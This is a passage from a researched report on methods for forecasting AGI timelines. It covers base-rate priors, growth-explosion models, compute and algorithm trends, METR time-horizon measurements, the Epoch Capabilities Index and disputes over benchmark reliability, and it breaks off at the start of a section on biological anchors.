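If we count from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 70 years by 2026, and the rule gives them a 10/81 chance, or about 12 percent, of succeeding in the next ten years. If we count from the image-recognition successes of 2012, they had failed for only 14 years, and the chance is 10/25, or 40 percent. After n years of failure, the rule gives an even chance of success within another n + 1 years, so the median is 2097 on the first count and 2041 on the second.

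The rule gives no reason to prefer either date. Someone who starts in 2012 presumably thinks that earlier methods could never have worked, so their failure is uninformative. That may be true, but it is a judgement about how AI works, and the method was supposed to avoid such judgements. Starting in 2012 also favours a date that people remember because something succeeded.

A worse problem is that in 1956 the rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 percent within ten years. With months instead of years as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99 percent. Anyone who knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away would have rejected these numbers.

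### Semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, kept Laplace's method but changed the starting assumption. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In his version the forecaster chooses f, the chance of success on the first trial. After n failures, the chance for the next trial is

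1/(1/f + n)

and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m/(1/f + n + m − 1). Laplace's rule is the special case where f is 1/2. If f is 1/300, success has an even chance of coming within the first 299 trials.

A low f makes the start date much less important, as these chances of AGI in the ten years after 2026 show:

| Counting from | Failed years | Laplace (f = 1/2) | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 |
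|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |

When f is 1/300, the forecaster expected a long wait from the start, so 70 years of failure are not very surprising and only lower the annual chance to 1/370. In this framework, a very low probability of AGI soon has to come mainly from an initial belief that the problem is extremely hard.

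If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC and every year counts equally, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 falls to about 0.2 percent. Davidson objects that a year of ancient history contained far less technological progress than a modern one. When he weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counts as only 139 to 220 modern years. With f at 1/300, the chance is then about 3 percent.

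The important choice is now f. He looked for it in four reference classes:

- *Technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build.* He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out the failures, so alongside an optimistic 1/50 he gives a conservative estimate of 1/300.
- *Ambitious technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020.* If there are about ten of these and each has a high f, the world should expect several transformative technologies every decade. He takes this to mean that f is below 1/100, and perhaps below 1/300.
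- *Developments that transformed work and society.* If there have been only two, f should be below about 1/130.
- *Notable mathematical conjectures.* AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year.

The conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant class, because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. The first class is the most relevant but contains few examples. He combined the four by judgement and chose a range for f of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. He calls all the arguments "fairly weak" and thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Tripling f from 1/300 to 1/100 raises his estimate of the probability of AGI between 2021 and 2036 from about 4 percent to 9 percent.

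### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort. The same framework can instead treat each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computing power used for the largest training run, as a trial. It uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much effort AGI requires. It could be ten or ten thousand times the effort so far.

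These versions give higher probabilities because both inputs were growing fast. The number of AI papers, for example, had grown by about 11 percent a year for 20 years, while American research as a whole had historically grown by about 4 percent a year. The table shows Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
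| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

He combined the versions by giving each a weight of 30 percent and keeping 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights to reflect that no one had built AGI by 2020. A version in which this had a 50 percent chance would double in weight relative to one in which it had a 25 percent chance. The result was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. Other plausible inputs gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

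The version that counts computing power is now out of date. In 2020 the largest training run used about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million. The report assumed that computing would become 100 times cheaper by 2036 and that the largest run would then cost either $100 million or $100 billion. In the cautious scenario, the $100 million run would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. By public estimates, the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, so nearly all the trials that this scenario spread over 16 years took place in the first five.

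Faster growth in computing power brings the trials forward, but each trial that passes without AGI lowers the estimated chance that the next will succeed. One variant counts each tenfold increase in computation as a trial. It starts at 10²¹ operations and gives AGI an even chance within 20 steps, by 10⁴¹, a rough estimate of all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. After n steps without success, the chance of success in the next m steps is about m/(20 + n + m). In 2020, 2.5 steps had failed and the expensive scenario allowed for another 6.3 by 2036, which gave 22 percent. At 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 5.7 steps have failed and about 3.1 remain in the same scenario, which gives 11 percent. The probability for the coming decade therefore depends on how much further computing power can grow.

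### Objections to the framework

One objection to the simple version is that the chance of success can't have been constant, since AGI was surely more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested this with a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He adjusted the model to give the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years as the simple version. With f at 1/300, the chance of AGI arriving between 2021 and 2036 was 4.2 percent in the simple version, 5.4 percent with two required achievements, and 6.9 percent with 100.

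The answer rises because this model doesn't include how many of the achievements are still missing, so it allows for the possibility that only one remained in 2020. A forecaster who knew that several were missing would get a lower figure. The test therefore shows that assuming a constant chance causes little error if the forecaster has agreed to ignore the state of AI, but it can't justify that choice.

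Three academic reviews accompany the report, and one reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability for such deep uncertainty. For example, a forecaster would give heads a 50 percent chance for both a coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias, despite knowing far more about the first. Part of the report's response is to weight many versions of the calculation and publish the whole range of results. This helps readers see how much the inputs matter, but the weights are still guesses.

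In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson contrasts a paper that makes its assumptions clear in the introduction with one that leaves readers to search for them. His complaint matters because the report's assumptions produce nearly all of its result. The published version does put its main inputs in a table near the beginning, and it comes with a tool that lets readers enter their own.

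The framework's most serious limitation is that it leaves out evidence from AI systems themselves. In 2021 its author warned that its near-term probabilities were too high, because AI systems then were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, many forecasters thought evidence from newer systems suggested the probabilities were too low. Someone who starts with a probability of a few percent needs strong evidence to reach a forecast like that of Lifland and colleagues, and can at least ask whether the evidence is strong enough.

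### Hanson's growth modes

Historical growth rates give forecasters more data than a count of past transformations. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. He interpreted the data as a series of long periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the one before. He estimated that output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and that it would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry.

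To join two periods with outputs x and y, he combined them as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the old and new economies add together. The larger a is, the more abrupt the switch. The best fit gave 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and improved it. By this estimate, the industrial transition was still under way, and he used this to explain why output was doubling only about every 15 years.

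If there is another transition and growth speeds up by as much as it did in earlier ones, output would double about every two weeks. Hanson calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on which curve he fits. When he joined the periods by simple addition and allowed for four of them, the curve fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, but the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The date of the next transition is no more certain. Based on how much the economy grew in earlier periods, it would come in 1963, 2032 or 2066 under the simple version, and in 1976 or 1996 under his preferred version.

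The preferred version also implied that growth should be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or more than 11 percent a year. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

### Why accelerating growth reaches infinity

A smooth curve can describe the same history without separate periods. Suppose the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, y:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

If B is zero, growth is exponential and output stays finite forever. If B is 1, each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. When the first takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on. These add up to 2,000 years, however many there are, so output passes every finite level before then. The same happens for any B above zero, and the time left is

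1/(B × current growth rate)

A plausible explanation for this pattern is that a larger population has more people who might invent something, and everyone can use an invention at the same time. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people, who invented more.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this kind of curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion. Population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and then slowed because people in richer societies had fewer children. This broke the loop in which more output led to more people.

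### Roodman's random process

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models growth as depending on the size of the economy, depreciation and random shocks at every moment. For example, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, and all later history would start from a lower level. The model therefore gives a probability distribution over the path of world output. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a curve to the data without properly accounting for how far history might have strayed from it.

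He fitted it to estimates going back to 10,000 BC and found a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In projections starting from world output in 2019, the median year for output to reach infinity was 2047, and the chance that it would never explode was about 10⁻⁶⁹.

That last number holds only if the model is correct. If there is even a 1 percent chance that the equation is wrong, the real probability of no explosion is far higher. Roodman himself says that infinite output would conflict with the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might increase enormously, with AI the most likely cause, or growth might destroy something it depends on and collapse. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Roodman notes that the infinities disappear once the model includes natural resources that growth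 can affect, and that an explosion can then turn into an implosion.

### Ancient data and modern growth

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, so the economic historian Brad DeLong, whose long series both Hanson and Roodman discuss, inferred it from estimates of ancient population and an assumed relationship between population growth and income per person. The early part of the series is therefore mostly a guess at population multiplied by a guess at income per person. Hanson found that the figures for before 10,000 BC rested on forty-year-old speculations from a single source, and he replaced them with estimates based partly on genetics.

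Another reason for caution is that Roodman's model fits the data too closely. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the distributions it predicts, whereas only a fifth would if the model were well calibrated. Apparently, either history was less random than the model allows for, or the historical estimates are smoother than the real history. The second explanation is quite likely, since historians often fill the gaps between a few rough figures with a steady trend.

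Even good data might not settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. Hanson's study included a smooth curve that reached infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10 percent, much worse than that of his sequences of exponentials, though those had more parameters to adjust. The distinction matters for forecasting because a smooth curve gives a date for the explosion, whereas a history of two or three steps mainly shows that another could happen.

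The most recent data are the best, and they don't show acceleration. World output grew by nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has grown by about 3 percent a year since. With B at 0.55 and growth at 3 percent, the formula for the time left gives 61 years from 2019, or an explosion in 2080. An explosion in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. This calculation leaves out the random shocks, but it shows how far recent growth has fallen below the long-run curve.

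Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder of the two to explain. In standard growth models, output grows at a constant rate only because economists assume that something, such as population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Yet American output per person has grown by about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s. He therefore can't rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer trend, though he acknowledges that they could equally be the start of a slowdown.

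Recent work on productivity makes the slowdown more plausible. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not by equal percentages. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If it rises from 100 to 102 in a year and keeps adding 2 each year, its growth rate starts at 2 percent and falls to 1 percent by the time it reaches 200.

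This doesn't rule out another acceleration. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the yearly additions to productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Total output can also accelerate while productivity grows more slowly, if labour and capital increase fast enough. But the finding that productivity growth is additive is strong evidence against extending a smooth acceleration through the present.

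### The case for 30 percent growth

Output cannot become infinite, so a forecaster needs a finite threshold for growth. Economists and forecasters often call growth above 30 percent a year *explosive*. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. Standard extrapolations predict growth of about 3 percent or less. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 percent and in under three years at 30 percent.

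AI could cause such growth by restoring the feedback loop that ended when people started having fewer children. A richer society can build more computers, even if it doesn't have more human researchers. If AI can replace people in both production and research, more output pays for more AI workers, who then produce more output and more inventions. Growth models that include automated research show under what conditions this would be enough to make growth accelerate.

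The historical argument depends on why growth stopped accelerating. If the main cause was slower population growth, AI could remove that constraint by adding workers, and the long record before 1960 becomes relevant again. If new ideas have become much harder to find, or growth depends on land, energy and experiments that take time, AI workers might push growth well above 3 percent without bringing it near 30 percent. The growth record alone can't show which of these would happen.

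## Estimates from trends in computing power and AI performance

Forecasters extrapolate measured trends when they want to account for how good AI systems have become, which base rates and growth records do not. Some trends track *inputs*, meaning the computing power, money and better algorithms that developers put into AI. Others track *outputs*, meaning what the finished systems can do, measured by scores on single benchmarks, indices that combine many benchmarks, or the length of task a system can complete. Inputs are easier to project, but outputs are better evidence of how close AI is to a milestone.

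### Computing power, spending and algorithms

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the running time. For example, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish the total now, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they assume 40 percent and the true share is 30 percent, their estimate is a third too high, which is a small error in a series that has grown more than a thousandfold.

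Between 2020 and 2025, the computing power used in the largest training run grew roughly 4.4-fold a year. Epoch AI's longer series shows similar growth of four- to fivefold a year. Cheaper computing explains part of this growth, and higher spending the rest. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with an error range of roughly 2 to 3.

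These series are steady because developers must order chips and secure electricity long before they start training. Sarma and colleagues add that the investment reflects informed bets by people risking their own money.

Progress in algorithms is harder to measure. Researchers pick a level of performance and estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. For language models up to 2023, Epoch AI found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months. This means each operation achieved about 2.8 times more every year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Multiplying by the 4.4-fold annual growth in training compute gives the growth in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. It grew about 12-fold a year, with a range of 8 to 23. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of algorithmic progress.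 Although algorithmic progress is treated as an input, estimating it requires measuring performance, so the estimate has all the weaknesses of the benchmarks used.

Even a perfect record of training compute would miss some important improvements. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark had risen from about 10 to 25 percent since the start of the year. Gains like this came largely without bigger training runs, because developers had made more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers.

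In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier and that extra computing power did not explain the speedup. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speedup.

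The largest training run also accounts for a shrinking share of the computing power companies use. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62 percent from September, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### How METR measures a time horizon

The most widely used output series is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one task, which takes a person about three seconds, the model picks out which of four files is a script. A task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run 30 times faster.

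Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks with no human times, METR used its researchers' estimates.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results:

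P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6. With that value, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours has a 23 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing one of about 24 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 50 percent horizons were four to six times as long as 80 percent horizons. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's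 Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that longer tasks are harder because an AI might have the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The measured gaps are wider, so something else must also vary between tasks.

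The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone, as is often assumed. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would. An AI with a two-hour horizon also has better than even odds on some two-hour tasks and worse on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

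### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gave a doubling time of 207 days (95 percent confidence interval: 166 to 240). They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's score.

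The slope depends heavily on which years the fit includes. The estimates below use METR's original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1, the expanded suite that METR (2026) introduced in January.

| Models in the fit | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| 2024 only | Original | 143 days | 5.9 times |
| Since 2019 | 1.1 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
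| Since 2023 | 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

A short window reveals a real change of pace sooner, but it contains fewer models, so one or two unusual ones can skew the trend. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) chose intermediate values of 4 and 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They regard the horizon trend as flawed but the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding.

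The January revision raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a statistical device that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme, and the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Such choices can change a model's estimated horizon considerably even when the model itself has not changed. GPT-5's went from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes in January, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave it as three hours in April.

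Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), question whether equal multiples on this scale represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed much of this range during 2024, which probably makes the trend since then look steeper than the underlying progress. They also note that 29 percent of the tasks have no valid human time, so the analysis relies on an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

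### The top of the scale

METR can measure a model's horizon only if the model fails some of the tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress even at the fastest rate in the table.

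In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Because the figure is a lower bound, it doesn't show whether growth had sped up or slowed down.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new version on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

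Longer tasks extend the scale but make it harder to calibrate. METR typically collected about four human attempts per task. For a task that takes a month, four attempts would need about 670 hours of skilled work, and failed attempts would not count towards the average. As tasks get longer, METR will have to estimate more of the human times instead of measuring them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

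The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, covers more kinds of test and has no fixed ceiling. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, even though no model has taken all of them. Its method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

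Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. This method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common. For example, if an old model was scored only on an easy test and a new model only on a hard one, a middling model scored on both links the two tests.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set GPT-5's score at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Nguyen and Fithian point out that combining so many tests makes the index harder to interpret than a time horizon in hours. For example, a manager couldn't tell from a score of 167 what the model could do.

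The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the highest score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and around 15 points a year afterward. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress on this measure therefore sped up in 2024 and has been steady since.

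That analysis covers models the public knows about. METR also had Anthropic's scores for three stronger internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could reflect one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. With the internal models included, progress at Anthropic since October 2025 looks about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR puts the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain, and that allowing for this leaves a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, since its speed-up looks smaller when compared with theirs.

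The ECI and the time horizon have moved together. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, which is close to what forecasters estimate from METR's data. The agreement isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate could be right, but it assumes that the rule holds beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

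### From 16 hours to a working year

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster divides the target by the starting value, counts the doublings between them and multiplies by the doubling time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings. The result depends mostly on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | From 16 hours at 50% success | From 4 hours at 80% success |
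|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 131 days | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 207 days | 4.0 years | 5.1 years |

Starting from the values for Claude Mythos Preview and counting from the spring of 2026, the 50 percent horizon would reach a working year around the end of 2027 on the fastest trend and in the spring of 2030 on the slowest. Because the starting value of 16 hours was a lower bound, the true dates could be earlier. If the horizon was really 32 hours, reaching a working year would take one fewer doubling, which saves three months at the fast rate and seven at the slow one. The choice of slope matters more, as it usually does in long-range trend forecasts, and changes the date by more than two years.

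*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to the same 2,000 hours, leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It calculates an error range by refitting the line 10,000 times on random resamples of the models. The paper notes that this range covers only the uncertainty from which models are in the sample, not the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks.

All these dates assume that each doubling takes about as long as the last. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this assumption can fail, and nobody knows how difficulty changes as tasks grow from a week to a year. Long projects might be only slightly harder than short ones for a system that can plan and correct its own mistakes, because most of a year's work consists of shorter pieces. They might be much harder if success depends on remembering earlier decisions or noticing after six months that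 the original plan was wrong.

No one has shown that a work-year horizon would be transformative, either. METR says that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can do a professional's day of work, because the tasks METR tests are self-contained, unlike most jobs. The tasks are also mostly about software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some other kind of work were 100 times shorter and grew at the same rate, it would reach any given length 6.6 doublings later, a delay of 1.6 to 3.8 years.

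Forecasters who use the trend therefore choose a threshold by judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that an AI would need an 80 percent horizon of three years to replace a company's programmers. He cut this to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

### Saturated, leaked and flawed tests

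Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of their release, according to Sarma and colleagues. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the best score was about 5 percent when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a much better model can score only slightly higher. The last few percentage points may also depend on mistakes in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems.

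Another problem is that developers train models on much of the public internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This *contamination* raises scores without improving general ability. It can also make a trend too steep, because newer models have had more chances to see the answers.

Models may have seen the answers to SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, because its problems come from well-known open-source projects whose solutions are public. Kwa and colleagues used it to check their time-horizon trend and found a doubling time of about 70 days, half the 143 days they got from their own tasks for 2024. They suspected that the difference came from the estimates of how long people needed to solve the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit in which it found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4 percent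 of the 138 problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers. The share in the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. Even so, the 70-day figure now looks like weak support for a faster trend.

Test makers can guard against leaks by keeping their questions secret, replacing them every month or generating new ones for each test, but these measures don't change which abilities the test covers. Almost every benchmark consists of tasks that a program can mark. Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer, so benchmarks tend to measure AI in the areas where developers can train it most easily.

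In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because METR's tasks don't involve other people, few penalize mistakes, and few require careful use of a limited resource. He also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample.

Kwa and colleagues had already tested part of this. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on them. This suggests that the measured time horizons are too long for real work, but that their growth rate may be about right. The test was limited, however, because a program could mark even the messiest tasks. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when people judged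 the work as a whole.

### The dispute over real work

Figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 made it possible to compare these trends with AI's record inside the companies that build it. Naam estimates from them that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons implied by the ECI are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. He also says that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. Google has published figures for only one period, so the growth of its horizon is unknown.

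The 16 minutes is Naam's calculation, and he raised it to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools. OpenAI itself reports success rates for tasks grouped by how long a person would need. Fitting METR's kind of curve to two of those groups, with each group placed at its geometric midpoint, gives a rough check:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
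| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, Naam is right that horizons inside OpenAI are short and that the 80 percent horizon has hardly grown. But the 50 percent horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks but remained unreliable at short ones.

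The 80 percent horizons are sensitive to small changes in the data because they are much shorter than the two-hour tasks used to calculate them. If the agents had completed 32 percent of the longest tasks in October instead of 35 percent, the curve would be steeper and the implied 80 percent horizon would be 28 minutes. Naam had more data, since OpenAI's charts cover other task lengths too, but his estimate of slow growth still depends on how he fitted the curve and adjusted the data.

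Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes someone new to the project. In a test by Kwa and colleagues on some of METR's own coding jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the work, this would shrink the 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference and considers the remaining gap too large to dismiss.

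OpenAI's data also have weaknesses. An AI system classified which attempts succeeded, and the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) left cases with uncertain outcomes out of its success rates. People also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers gave agents more demanding work as the year went on, so the October tasks may have been harder than March tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. But researchers may also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves, which would exaggerate it. In November OpenAI reported success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users, so a change in the mix of work could change the average considerably.

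A separate experiment by METR supports Naam's view that AI still struggles with open-ended research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors did roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1 percent gain in speed. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per attempt, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, found gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The budget above which people were better value than AI was at most $3,300. Stronger models have come out since.

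Benchmarks can also understate progress. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not been rising much faster, even though AI has started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The growth rate matters more to a forecast than the size of the gap. Closing a 33-fold gap takes five doublings, or about 15 months if each takes 89 days and almost three years if each takes 207. If the 80 percent horizon inside OpenAI really grew only from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, it doubles about every 19 months, and closing the gap would take eight years. That slower rate applies to work that nobody checks. When a researcher can quickly spot a failure and retry, a 50 percent success rate may already save time.

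## Models of the computing power needed and of AI speeding up its own research

Extending a trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level the trend must reach and can assume that the pace will hold. Some models set that level by estimating how much computing power transformative AI would need. Others drop the assumption of a steady pace and calculate how progress would change as AI takes over the research that improves it.

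### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to estimate how much computation a developer might need to build transformative AI is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. The human brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra estimated the computation needed to match it, using six comparisons that she called anchors.

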